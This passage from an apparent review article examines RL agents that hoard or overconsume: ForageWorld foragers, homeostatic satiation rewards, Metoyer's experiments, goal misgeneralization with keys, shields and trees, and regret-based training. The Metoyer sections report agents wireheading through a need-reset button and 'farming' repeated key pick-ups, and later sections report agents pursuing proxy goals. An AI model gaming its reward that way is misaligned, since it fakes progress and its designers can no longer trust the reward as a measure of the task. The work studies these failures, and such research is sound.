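Discounting also limits how far ahead the agent benefits from preparing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used γ = 0.99, so a loss of reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value, and a loss 500 steps away for less than 1%. An agent trained this way gains little discounted reward from storing food against a distant famine.

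### From waiting to exploring

Early in training, the agents stayed close to their starting point for long periods, a behaviour the researchers call "fishing". Presumably a cow sometimes wandered within reach. In a behaviour log, such an agent would look like an extreme case of overstaying, even though it stayed only because it hadn't learned to find food elsewhere.

The agents' behaviour changed abruptly after about 20,000 rounds of training, or 1.3 billion steps. They began to travel much farther, made tools more often and balanced food against water better. They also gradually became better at dealing with predators. According to the researchers' settings, pruning, which removes the network's weakest connections, began at about the same point. Pruning might have contributed to the change, although pruned and unpruned networks ended up performing about equally well.

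A fully trained agent starts exploring each new world in loops. It walks out from its starting point, comes back, and sets off again in a different direction, going farther each time. Once it has seen much of the world, it mostly walks directly between places where it has already found food, with some further exploration along the way. Ants and bees search in similar loops in unfamiliar surroundings. The reward contains no bonus for exploring, so the agents must have learned to explore because it helped them meet their needs.

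The trained agents ate about once every 95 steps and drank about once every 29. A full agent earns nothing extra from eating another cow, so they did not have to eat as fast as possible.

### Choosing a patch to revisit

Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed 7,978 decisions that five agents made about returning to a patch. They treated each choice as happening 50 steps before the agent ate, and fitted a statistical model to find what distinguished the chosen patches from the others.

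Agents most strongly favoured patches they had visited recently and those where they had seen more cows. To a lesser extent, they avoided patches where they had met predators or eaten a lot, and favoured patches where they had estimated their own position less accurately. Nearby water made no detectable difference. The researchers describe a mild preference for patches where the agent had previously stayed longer, but their table of results shows a slight preference for patches where it had stayed for less time.

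It makes sense for an agent to prefer patches with many cows and avoid heavily used ones. The preference for recently visited patches is harder to explain, because patches refill slowly and a forager that has just emptied one should give it time to recover. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in a later article with the same title, suggest that the agent may remember recent patches more clearly. Some of the apparent preference could also be a preference for short trips, because the patch an agent visited last is often the closest and the statistical model didn't include distance.

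The model also leaves most of the agents' choices unexplained. Its fit implies that it assigned the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of about 53%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With nearly 8,000 decisions, even a weak influence can be statistically significant.

### How far ahead the network looks

To find out what the agents remembered and anticipated, the researchers used a linear decoder to estimate their positions from the activity of the recurrent layer. The decoder did better than chance for positions up to 50 to 100 steps in the past or future. The researchers interpret the estimates of future positions as evidence of implicit planning, meaning that the network plans without a separate model of its environment.

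That is possible, but the position of an agent walking steadily along a familiar route is predictable even if the agent decides each step as it goes. A stricter test would place two patches at equal distances in different directions and check whether the network's activity predicts the agent's choice before it turns towards one.

The result also depended on the extra training in estimating position. Without that training, the decoder did no better than chance, so survival reward alone didn't produce a position signal that the decoder could read. The agents also performed worse in large worlds, but not in small ones. Their movement patterns changed little, however, so the exploratory loops don't seem to depend on that signal.

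If the network does plan, looking 100 steps ahead would cover about the time until the agent's next meal. That is also roughly how far ahead an agent with γ = 0.99 has reason to look. Nothing in the decoding results suggests that the agents were preparing for needs much later than that.

### Did the agents keep more than they could use?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that the agents kept their resources balanced, and they plot food and water levels over training. But they don't give numbers for these levels in the text or calculate how large a reserve would have been useful, so their results can't show whether the agents held more than that.

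The rate of eating doesn't show whether the agent wastes food either. Suppose a cow restored four units of food and the agent lost three between meals. Its food level would rise to the maximum, and from then on it would waste a quarter of what it ate. If it lost four units between meals, it would eat just as often but waste nothing. The researchers don't state how much a cow restores or how quickly hunger grows.

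Even an agent that kept its food at the maximum wouldn't necessarily be hoarding. The maximum is only about twice the threshold, so the agent can hold at most about five units in reserve. All five might be useful, because cows wander off and predators can block the way to a patch.

Iron would make a better test of hoarding because the reward doesn't depend directly on how much of it an agent holds. Agents can use iron to make better weapons, so one that kept collecting it after making every weapon it could use would be hoarding by a clear standard. The researchers recorded how much iron each agent held but don't report the amounts.

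Researchers could also vary how much food the agents can store. For example, they could train new agents with the maximum food level raised to 100 and the threshold kept at 5. They could then estimate the useful reserve by simulation, since it would depend on how long shortages last and how dangerous it is to go out for food. If 20 units covered any likely shortage, an agent that filled up to 100 would be storing far more than it needed.

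The researchers tried limits of 48, 72 and 108 cows in the whole world and chose 108 because it gave a good balance between leaving patches and returning to them. The agents' tendency to leave and return is therefore partly a result of this tuning. A simpler comparison would need only agents like the ones already trained, tested under different limits. If agents kept more food in reserve when the limit was 48 than when it was 108, that would suggest that they adjusted their reserves to the risk of a shortage.

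Simmons-Edler and colleagues also didn't compare the agents' leaving times with an optimum, so their results can't show whether the agents overstayed. Calculating that optimum would be much harder than in a world with two identical patches. Charnov's theorem doesn't apply directly, because in ForageWorld a cow is worth more to a hungry agent than to a full one. A full but thirsty agent should leave for a lake even when there are cows all around it, and a nearby predator can make it worth leaving a good patch early. Researchers could get closer to the theorem's conditions by switching off the predators and keeping health, water and energy constant, but the agent would still have to decide how hungry to get before its next meal.

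Some foraging tests give no information about when an agent would stop foraging. In one test described in *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2025), the agent has to collect all ten pieces of food before its health runs out, so it never has a reason to leave any behind.

### Agents that can tell when they are full

An earlier experiment did measure how much food agents wasted. In *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024) trained agents to find food and avoid poison in a three-dimensional field. They were mainly studying how much visual processing an agent needs to survive, and used images ranging from red and blue apples to photographs of animals and vehicles.

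Each agent had a satiety level between 0 and 100, which fell at a constant rate, and the agent died when it reached zero. Each piece of food restored between 10 and 50 points, and any excess over 100 was lost. The reward on each frame equalled the agent's satiety, so, unlike in ForageWorld, a fuller agent always earned more.

Under this reward, an agent sometimes does better by waiting than by eating food as soon as it finds it. Suppose an agent has a satiety of 80, loses half a point per frame and has only one piece of food left, worth 50 points. If it eats at once, it wastes 30 of those points, lives for another 200 frames and earns a total reward of about 10,000. If it waits until its satiety is 50, it wastes nothing, lives for 260 frames and earns about 13,900. That is the best moment to eat if the agent doesn't discount future rewards. Discounting makes waiting less attractive, because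 the agent gives up some satiety now for more later.

Wasting food also harmed agents in the actual experiment. The world started with more food than poison, but new food and new poison appeared at the same rate. As an agent ate the food and left the poison, food became harder to find.

Sokoloski and colleagues gave some of the agents a direct reading of their own satiety. Watching recordings, the researchers saw that these agents often stopped in front of food when they were nearly full and ate it later. In one version of the task, where handwritten digits marked the different kinds of food and poison, agents with the reading spent more than twice as much time standing still as agents without it. The researchers also measured waste directly and found that agents with the reading wasted a much smaller share of their food in every version of the task.

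Hunger probably doesn't explain why agents with the satiety reading wasted less food than similar agents without it. Agents with the reading generally lived longer, so they were probably better fed and had more opportunities to waste food. Hunger may explain why agents wasted less in the harder versions, since a hungry agent has more room for each meal.

The food that agents ate beyond 100 points added nothing to their satiety or reward. Eating it was the closest thing to hoarding in either experiment, but it doesn't indicate that they had learned to prefer having more. The simplest agents had no memory and couldn't sense their satiety, so they couldn't tell a meal they needed from one they would mostly waste. Not knowing the food's value also led to waste, which was highest in the version with apples, where every kind of food looked the same and an agent couldn't tell whether it would gain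 10 points or 50.

Sokoloski and colleagues found that recurrent agents without a direct reading of their satiety wasted more food than agents with no memory. An agent that remembers its recent meals can work out roughly how full it is, and the recurrent networks did carry information about satiety. The agents had at least some of the information they needed to hold back, but they hadn't learned to use it that way.

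## Rewards that stop paying once a need is met

ForageWorld's reward stopped rising once the agent's food passed a threshold, but the agent could collect the reward again on every step it stayed alive. A satiation reward, by contrast, is given only when a need shrinks, so the total reward an agent can get has a ceiling. Some researchers consider this safer than rewarding every unit an agent gathers. The ceiling removes the incentive to gather without limit, but it doesn't cap the amount gathered or ensure that training will find the behaviour that gets the most reward.

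### Drives and set points

The best-known satiation reward comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. They wanted to explain how animals learn to keep quantities such as body temperature and glucose within safe limits. Each quantity has an ideal level, called its set point. The drive, D, measures how far the animal's current state is from all its set points together. The reward for an action is the amount by which D falls:

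reward = D before the action − D after the action

Food therefore earns a hungry animal a positive reward. Eating beyond the set point increases D, so the reward is negative.

The general formula for the drive is

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

where h₁ is the current level of the first quantity, h₁* is its set point, and n and m are constants. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive for a single need is the square of the shortfall. A unit of food then earns 19 points when the agent is ten units short, but only one point when it is one unit short. Other needs matter too. An agent that is two units short of food earns 3 points for a unit of food if it has enough water, but only 0.8 if it is also three units short of water. Keramati and Gutkin note that animals behave similarly, working harder for food when they are hungrier and less hard when another need is pressing.

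### Why the total has a ceiling

Suppose an agent's set point is 10 units of food, it starts with 4, and D is simply the distance between the two.

| Step | Event | Food level | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 4 | 6 | |
| 1 | Eats 3 units | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Uses up 2 units | 5 | 5 | −2 |
| 3 | Eats 5 units | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The total reward is (6 − 3) + (3 − 5) + (5 − 0) = 6. The 3 and the 5 are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel, which makes this a telescoping sum. However many steps the agent takes, its total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive. The drive D can't be negative, so the total can't exceed the starting drive.

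Without discounting, the agent would earn the same 6 points if it starved for 1,000 steps and then ate its fill. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to a hill walk in which every climb cancels a descent, so that only the heights of the start and finish matter. Discounting gives the agent a reason to hurry. With γ = 0.99, going straight from 4 units to 10 is worth 6 points now but only 2.2 if the agent does it 100 steps later. In an endless task, the discounted total is

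D₀ − (1 − γ)·(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the starting drive and D₁, D₂ and so on are its later values. The ceiling is still D₀. The formula also shows why, as Keramati and Gutkin prove, the policy that earns the most discounted reward is the one that keeps the discounted sum of later drives as small as possible.

The set point no longer limits eating if the designer adds a separate reward for it. Keramati and Gutkin use such a bonus to model very tasty food, and their simulated agents then settled above the set point. How far an agent should overshoot depends on how the drive grows with distance from the set point. Suppose each unit of food carries a bonus of 6 points and the agent uses up no food. If the drive is the square of the distance, the first four units past the set point subtract 1, 3, 5 and 7 points, so the agent should stop after three. If the drive is the distance itself,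 every extra unit subtracts only one point, so the agent should never stop eating.

### Agents that hold resources near a set point

In the original theory, an agent's internal state changes only when it acts, so it can reach its set point once and then do nothing. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* that real animals use up food all the time. They added continual depletion, so the agent has to keep gathering to stay at its set point.

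Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, trained agents on a grid with four resources that never ran out. An agent automatically absorbed whatever was on each square it entered, so it had to leave a rich area to avoid overshooting its set point, or target level, for a resource. A single deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action, learned to keep all four levels close to their set points, usually slightly below them. An agent with a separate network for each need learned faster. When the researchers fixed one level at 20, far above anything the agents had experienced, the single network lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the agent with separate networks coped better.

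*Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that learned to walk back and forth between two resources and keep its levels near set points of 1 and 2. It also describes an earlier experiment by Yoshida and colleagues in which a plain reward for capturing food did not produce this kind of regulation.

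The method now works on problems much more complex than small grids. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review agents that learn from images, control simulated bodies with continuous movements and operate as physical robots. They also mention a proposal that people value money in the same way, by setting financial targets that act as set points. If so, a person's desire for more money should weaken as they approach their target, unless they keep raising it.

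These experiments are good evidence that a satiation reward can teach an agent to stop consuming. They provide less evidence about hoarding, because the agents in the two grid and field experiments consumed everything as they gathered it and could not store any outside the body.

### The safety case for bounded objectives

Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, argues that AI safety research has neglected objectives that stop giving reward once a need is met. Most test environments reward an agent for maximising something without limit, but too much food or water harms an animal just as too little does. An agent that loses points for both has no reason to be greedy. Pihlakas also argues that a bounded objective gives an agent less to gain from extreme actions. For objectives without a natural limit, such as earning money, Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns, so that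 a large amount of one thing can't make up for neglecting another.

Pihlakas built several small grid worlds to test whether agents can learn such objectives. In the simplest, food always earns points. In another, the agent also loses points when it is too hungry or too full. Pihlakas trained agents with three standard algorithms for about a million steps in each world and tested them on new layouts. Each setting had 100 training runs. The table shows average scores, with a range where Pihlakas tried several network designs.

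| Agent | Unlimited food reward | Penalties for too little and too much |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 |
| DQN | 19.86 to 19.88 | −91.56 to −90.68 |
| PPO | 4.47 to 9.46 | −92.35 to −92.28 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 |

DQN was almost perfect when more food was always better, so it could find and eat food. With the two penalties, it did no better than random actions. PPO's low score with the penalties is less informative, because PPO was already poor at the simpler task. When Pihlakas used the same layout for training and testing, the best DQN design improved to −72.91, still far below the hand-written rules. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, scored 19.95 and −92.75, but Pihlakas tested it only once in each world.

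These scores show that a bounded objective can be much harder to learn than an unbounded one. Each score adds the penalties for hunger and overeating together, so an agent with a very bad score may have starved rather than overeaten. Separate totals for the two penalties would show which happened.

In another of Pihlakas's worlds, food regrows more slowly when little is left and not at all once it is gone. Agents were rewarded only for food, with no penalty for overeating. An agent acting at random scored 9.04, while DQN scored between 1.03 and 1.91. The random agent did better because it took a while to find the food, which gave the food time to spread across the map.

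### A button that resets every need

A satiation reward may also fail if the agent can satisfy its needs without doing anything useful. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents an action that let them do this. The experiments used two tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In both, the agent picks up a key and unlocks a door. It then walks to a goal in DoorKey, or picks up a ball in KeyCorridor. Finishing earns almost 1 point if the agent is quick and 0.1 if it only just beats the time limit.

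The agents also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need ran from 0 to 1, started at 0.5 and grew by a fixed amount per step. Picking something up or opening a door reduced the matching need to zero, and each new view reduced the need to see more by 0.1. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, which was also the most satiation reward an agent could earn in an episode.

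MiniGrid has an action called "done" that normally does nothing in these tasks. In half of the main comparison, Metoyer made it reset all three needs to zero. An agent could then collect the full 0.75 on its first step without going near the key. In each setting, Metoyer trained agents with PPO 20 times from different random starts, for two million steps each time. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

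Two settings varied in DoorKey: how fast the needs grew, and advantage normalisation, a common step in which PPO rescales its estimates of how much better or worse each action was than expected.

| Need growth per step | Normalisation | Solved with the reset | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
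| 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Altogether, agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the reset and 71 of 80 without it. They solved KeyCorridor in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

Metoyer calls this wireheading, which means interfering with one's own reward signal instead of doing the task. These agents behaved almost at random, although the word suggests compulsive button-pressing. At the slower growth rate, they pressed the button on 6 to 10% of steps, less often than the 14% expected from choosing evenly among seven actions. At the faster rate, they pressed it on 19 to 27%. They picked up the key in most DoorKey episodes but opened the door in only about one in six, and their episodes ran almost to the time limit.

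Resetting the needs could be worse than having no satiation reward. In DoorKey with normalisation on, agents rewarded only for finishing solved the task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the satiation reward with needs that grew by 1/160 per step raised this to 20, but making the needs resettable lowered it to 1.

Metoyer then deducted points for each press in that last setting:

| Penalty per press | Solved | Presses per 100 steps |
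|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 20 | 6.1 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0 |

A penalty of 0.1 was enough to restore the task, although the agents learned more slowly than those without a reset. Metoyer tested no penalties between 0.01 and 0.1.

### Why the reward was not to blame

The agents ignored the task and reset their needs instead, even though this earned much less reward than completing the task would have. An episode that doesn't end in success earns no task reward, and its satiation reward can't exceed 0.75, however often the agent presses the button.

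An agent that solves the task can earn both rewards. If it presses the button once and then follows a 17-step route to the goal, the median length of the shortest DoorKey solutions, it earns 0.75 for the press and 0.97 for finishing. The finishing reward is worth about 0.82 after discounting, so the total is nearly 1.6. For 200 layouts of each task, Metoyer found the shortest solution and calculated what it would earn. On every layout, and at every growth rate used in training, at least one way of solving the task earned more than 0.75, while the trained agents averaged about 0.7. In the best solutions Metoyer found with the reset available, the agent pressed the button once or twice and still finished.

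PPO could represent a better policy than the one it found, although the agents' limited view may have made the task harder to solve for a worthwhile reward. Metoyer's calculation used the whole layout, while the agents saw only a 7 × 7 area in front of them. But agents without the reset had the same view, and at the slower growth rate with normalisation on, they solved DoorKey in about 20 steps. The discounted reward for finishing that quickly is about 0.8, which exceeds the ceiling even before counting any satiation reward. With the reset available, an agent could have used the same policy and left the button alone.

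Metoyer offers an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the button about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode, which keeps its needs low and earns most of the 0.75. It can gain little more from the satiation reward except by timing its presses better. Presses also bring relief often, while a random agent rarely reaches the goal, so PPO may learn mainly from the presses. This fits Metoyer's logs, in which all but one of the 80 DoorKey agents reached the goal at least once, usually early in training, but few showed any sign of having learned to reach it again.

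The reset also removed some useful guidance. Normally, an agent earns a reward the first time it uses the key and the first time it uses the door, which leads it towards the goal. If its needs are already close to zero, it earns almost nothing for either. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents rewarded only for finishing also lacked this guidance and still solved KeyCorridor in all 20 runs.

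The experiments tested one algorithm on two small tasks, with nearly the same settings throughout. Metoyer did not vary the setting that encourages PPO to act randomly, though it was an obvious one to test given how random the agents remained. Because of a programming error, the agents also earned nothing for opening doors in the first episode of each training environment. The error doesn't affect the 0.75 ceiling, but its effect on learning is unknown.

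### Picking up the same key again and again

Some agents without a reset button found another way to avoid the task. They picked up the key, dropped it and picked it up again, sometimes until time ran out. Metoyer calls this farming and counted an agent as a farmer if it made more than five rewarded repeats per episode. In DoorKey with normalisation on, farming depended strongly on how fast the needs grew:

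| Need growth per step | Runs that ended in farming |
|---|---|
| 1/640 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/160 | 0 of 20 |
| 1/80 | 0 of 10 |
| 1/60 | 4 of 20 |
| 1/40 | 9 of 20, in each of two experiments |
| 1/30 | 18 of 20 |
| 1/20 | 9 of 10 |

The reward for each pick-up only reverses an earlier loss. At a growth rate of 1/20, an agent that puts the key down loses 0.0025 points as its need to pick things up rises from 0 to 0.05, and it regains the same 0.0025 by picking the key up again. Meanwhile, its needs to explore and to open doors keep growing. The farmers' satiation reward averaged between −1.54 and −1.27 in recorded episodes, and they earned less than the best solution on all 200 layouts. The best solutions at this growth rate usually included one extra pick-up, so a single repeat was worthwhile, but dozens were not.

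Metoyer also tried a fixed bonus for every event, with no limit on the total. Agents farmed it in all 20 runs, picking up the key about 297 times per episode and earning a total bonus of about 77. The bonus rewarded this repetition. Agents that farmed under a satiation reward had similar pick-up logs, but they had learned to repeat an action that lost them points overall.

Farming also depended on the algorithm and the task. With normalisation off, no agent with a satiation reward farmed. In KeyCorridor, agents repeatedly picked up the key early in training, but nearly all had stopped by the end, and every run solved the task.

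### Predictions that failed

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of experiments and grouped them into 23 hypotheses, of which nine failed. One failure is direct evidence on whether the reward explains the farming. Metoyer derived a formula for how tempting farming should be, based on the growth rate, the discount factor and the size of the satiation reward. By this formula, lowering the discount factor to 0.95 should have cut the number of farmers to two or fewer out of ten, but seven still farmed. Raising the reward at a slower growth rate should have brought farming back, but no agents farmed.

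Another hypothesis was that agents farmed because they discovered the key before the goal. To test this, Metoyer started some agents in the room with the goal early in training. If the hypothesis were correct, at most four agents in 20 runs should have farmed. Ten did, compared with nine without the change.

Metoyer also expected growing needs to make agents hurry, but agents whose needs never grew learned just as fast. The satiation reward seems to have helped mainly because agents received it once for the key and once for the door. Metoyer was too pessimistic in predicting that only three of 20 runs would be solved with the 0.1 penalty, and that 12 of 20 KeyCorridor runs would end in farming at the fastest growth rate.

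The successful predictions included the rise in farming with faster growth and the failure in KeyCorridor with the reset. Metoyer's files carry digital fingerprints from the second of the four planned rounds on, but outsiders can't verify when Metoyer made them.

### What the ceiling guarantees about gathering

An agent can keep gathering food forever even if its total reward has a ceiling. Suppose it starts six units below its set point and uses one unit of food every ten steps. To stay at the set point, it has to eat about 100 units in 1,000 steps and about 100,000 in a million. Its total reward never exceeds 6, and its food level hardly changes. To tell whether it has stopped accumulating food, a researcher would need to measure its food level, not the total it has eaten.

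The drive also includes only the quantities the designer chose. If it measures only the food in the agent's body, an agent with a bag could hoard berries in it without losing any reward. If the drive also included the bag, with its own set point, every berry above that level would reduce the agent's reward. Metoyer's version would not penalise the extra berries, because its needs stop at zero and picking something up after that has no effect on reward.

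For the quantities it covers, a satiation reward guarantees that an agent can't earn more by consuming endlessly than by meeting its needs and keeping them met. This is an advantage over a fixed reward for every unit, but it applies only to the best policy, which training may not find. Metoyer's farmers were trained on a reward with this property and still learned to pick up the same key dozens of times per episode.

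## Agents that over-collect when the environment changes

Metoyer's farmers picked up the same key over and over in the tasks they had trained on. Other agents collect sensibly throughout training and over-collect only when their environment changes. They learned to gather an object because doing so always helped them earn reward in training. In the new environment they still gather it skilfully, although collecting more no longer earns them anything. The object has become a proxy goal, which the agent pursues because it accompanied reward in training. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in situations unlike those of training.

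### Keys and chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) give a clear example of hoarding by a trained agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their maze game, Keys and Chests, the agent picks up any key it touches. Touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens but none for collecting keys. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

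The researchers trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on images of the maze, which also showed, in the top right corner, the keys it was holding. In the test mazes, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it tried to reach the pictures of the keys it already held, and kept trying for the rest of the episode, leaving chests unopened.

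This is hoarding, because once the agent holds a key for every closed chest, another key can't raise its reward. The agent also has no reason to keep a reserve, since keys don't spoil and no shortage is coming.

The published evidence is mostly a description of behaviour. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across several training runs, but they don't give the number of spare keys. They show that average reward was much lower in the test mazes than in the training mazes. That gap is hard to interpret because the maximum number of chests an agent can open may differ between the two. It is limited by the number of keys in a training maze and by the number of chests in a test maze.

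### How a useful means becomes a goal

In a training maze with five keys and ten chests, the agent can't collect more keys than it can use. After it has opened three chests, for example, seven are still closed and it can hold at most two keys. Every key it finds will open a chest, so a policy of collecting every key and a policy of collecting only useful keys produce the same behaviour until the agent reaches the test mazes. The same ambiguity arose with the agent that earned points for only its first ten coins.

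This explains why the agent could learn the wrong policy, but not why it did. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended objective or come up more often. Keys come up more often than reward because an agent has to find a key before it can open a chest. An agent that wanders at random early in training will pick up many keys it never uses.

The way PPO learns probably adds to the effect. PPO trains part of the network, the critic, to predict future reward, and it reinforces actions that turn out better than the critic predicted. Once the critic has learned that holding a key usually leads to an open chest, its prediction rises as soon as the agent picks up a key. Training then reinforces the steps that led to the key, even though the reward comes later. The agent can attend less to chests during training because they are plentiful and it soon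 comes across one once it has a key.

### What the spare keys cost

Suppose a maze has ten keys and three chests, and each spare key takes four extra steps to collect. An agent that collects all seven spare keys before opening any chest delays its reward by 28 steps. At γ = 0.99, this delay reduces its discounted reward by about a quarter (0.99²⁸ ≈ 0.75). But Langosco and colleagues used γ = 0.999, which makes the loss less than 3% (0.999²⁸ ≈ 0.97).

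The same delay can do much more harm when the episode has a time limit. If the agent would otherwise have opened the chests at steps 70, 90 and 110 of a 128-step episode, a 28-step delay pushes the openings to steps 98, 118 and 138, so the episode ends before the agent can open the third chest.

The size of the loss also affects whether the behaviour counts as goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition requires that the agent's reward be low in the new environment and that its path look more like the pursuit of some goal than like the output of a policy with no goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define low reward. An agent that opens every chest 28 steps late at γ = 0.999 still earns 97% of the reward it could have earned, so its reward is hardly low even though it is clearly hoarding keys.

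### Other explanations for the extra keys

The agent may have collected some of the surplus keys only because they were on its route. It picks up any key it walks over, and in a maze full of keys even the best path to the chests may cross several. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), who built their own version of the game, add in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that a short detour for a second key can be worthwhile if it saves a longer trip later. A raw count of collected keys therefore exaggerates the hoarding. The number of extra steps the agent takes compared with the best route would be a better measure.

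The route can't explain why the agent tried to reach the keys displayed in the corner, because those keys weren't in the maze. That behaviour suggests a crude rule, such as moving towards anything that looks like a key.

The agent may also have failed to compare the number of keys it held with the number of chests still closed, which it has to do to stop collecting at the right time. Both numbers were visible on the screen, so it didn't need a memory, but it never had to compare them in training. An agent with this problem would collect spare keys even if it didn't prefer keys to chests.

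A simple test could separate the two possibilities. Researchers could give the agent one key, then place a chest two steps away in one direction and a second key ten steps away in the other. An agent that merely can't tell when it has enough keys should open the chest first. If the agent goes to the distant key first, it has learned to favour keys even when that delays a nearby reward.

Researchers should also be careful about generalising from a few trained agents. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the yellow gem, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* retrained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version and found that the preference was arbitrary. The agents had learned to detect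 the goal through one colour channel of the image, and changing only the random seed could change their preference.

Examining the network may not show what an agent is pursuing either. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always beside a wall at the right-hand end. The critic learned to predict the most reward when the agent was next to the wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic alone would have suggested that the agent was trying to reach the wall, whereas its behaviour suggested that it was trying to move right. A critic that placed a high value on keys would likewise be weak evidence about what the agent would do in a new maze.

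### Collecting shields after the monsters have gone

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which the agents changed the environment themselves, whereas the researchers changed it in Keys and Chests. Each episode began with five monsters, five shields and five apples on a 14 × 14 grid. The agent earned a point for each apple and lost a point if a monster caught it without a shield. If it had a shield, the collision destroyed both the shield and the monster. Picking up a shield earned nothing. The agent could carry up to ten shields, and it could see the whole grid and how many shields it had.

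The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200-step episodes. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, when shields were useful. Later in the episode, the agents had often destroyed every monster. Agents trained on 25-step episodes still kept collecting shields, and they ate fewer apples than agents trained on longer episodes.

Agents trained on 100-step and 200-step episodes behaved almost identically. Once the monsters had gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random. These longer episodes had given the agents enough time without monsters to learn that shields were then useless.

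If no new monsters appear, as the published description implies, the agent can use at most five shields in an episode and none after the last monster has gone. Any shields beyond that are surplus. The limit of ten keeps the stock small, so what the agent loses is mostly time it could have spent collecting apples.

The agents trained on 25-step episodes ate some apples in training and never earned a point for a shield. This feedback was correct, but they had too little experience of the situation in which shields stop mattering. Shah and colleagues place the agents' behaviour between the intended goal of preferring shields only while monsters are around and the extreme proxy goal of always preferring them.

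Lengthening the episodes also changed how far ahead the agents had reason to plan, so it isn't certain that the time without monsters made the difference. Researchers could check by keeping episodes at 25 steps and starting some with no monsters. If that also stopped the agents from collecting useless shields, the range of situations would be the better explanation.

Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples, including this one, to produce goal misgeneralization. The experiment shows how an agent can come to hoard, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary training.

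### An agent that cuts down its own forest

Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that never stops learning and whose world never resets. It lives on a 10 × 10 grid with up to ten trees and earns a point for each one it chops down. The more trees are standing, the faster new ones appear. Their formula gives the following average waits for a new tree:

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait |
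|---|---|---|
| 9 | 29% | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 22% | 4.5 steps |
| 1 | 9% | 12 steps |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 steps |

An agent that keeps about nine trees standing can chop more than three times as many in the long run as an agent that keeps only one. Chopping the last tree is far worse than either strategy, because it practically ends the supply.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped a tree, so the forest stayed nearly full. Its reward rose as it became better at chopping. It then cut down every tree in most of its 256 training copies of the world, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to stop chopping when only one to three trees remained, and the forest recovered. By the end it chopped readily only when at least seven trees were standing, and the forest usually had six to nine.

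The agent was over-harvesting rather than hoarding, because it earned a point for each tree it harvested and stored nothing. Heavy discounting can't explain the collapse, because the same agent later learned to harvest sustainably for the same reward.

Shah and colleagues interpret the collapse as goal misgeneralization. Until the first peak in reward, chopping faster had always increased reward, so the agent's experience fitted both the intended goal of chopping sustainably and the goal of chopping as fast as possible. A simpler account is that the agent hadn't yet learned what happens when a forest runs out. The two accounts predict much the same behaviour, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

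In either case, the mistake became harder to correct, because an agent with no trees has almost nothing to learn from. When the researchers set the chance of a new tree appearing in an empty world to zero, the agent still cut down every tree, and none grew back.

### Choosing training levels by regret

Designers could stop agents from collecting surplus keys and shields by training them in situations where the surplus reduces their reward. But these situations may be rare, and designers may not know in advance which ones they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether an automatic method could find them.

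Their method uses regret, which for one level, or maze layout, is

regret = the best possible expected reward − the agent's expected reward

If the best policy would open three chests and the agent opens only one before time runs out, the agent's regret is two chests, ignoring discounting. If walls block every chest, the agent earns nothing but has zero regret, because no policy could have done better. High regret therefore identifies levels where the agent is making an avoidable mistake.

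Standard training samples levels at random and maximises average reward. Minimax-regret training instead uses an adversary, a program that searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and trains the agent on those levels. If the agent hoards keys, the adversary should find mazes where hoarding loses it a lot of reward.

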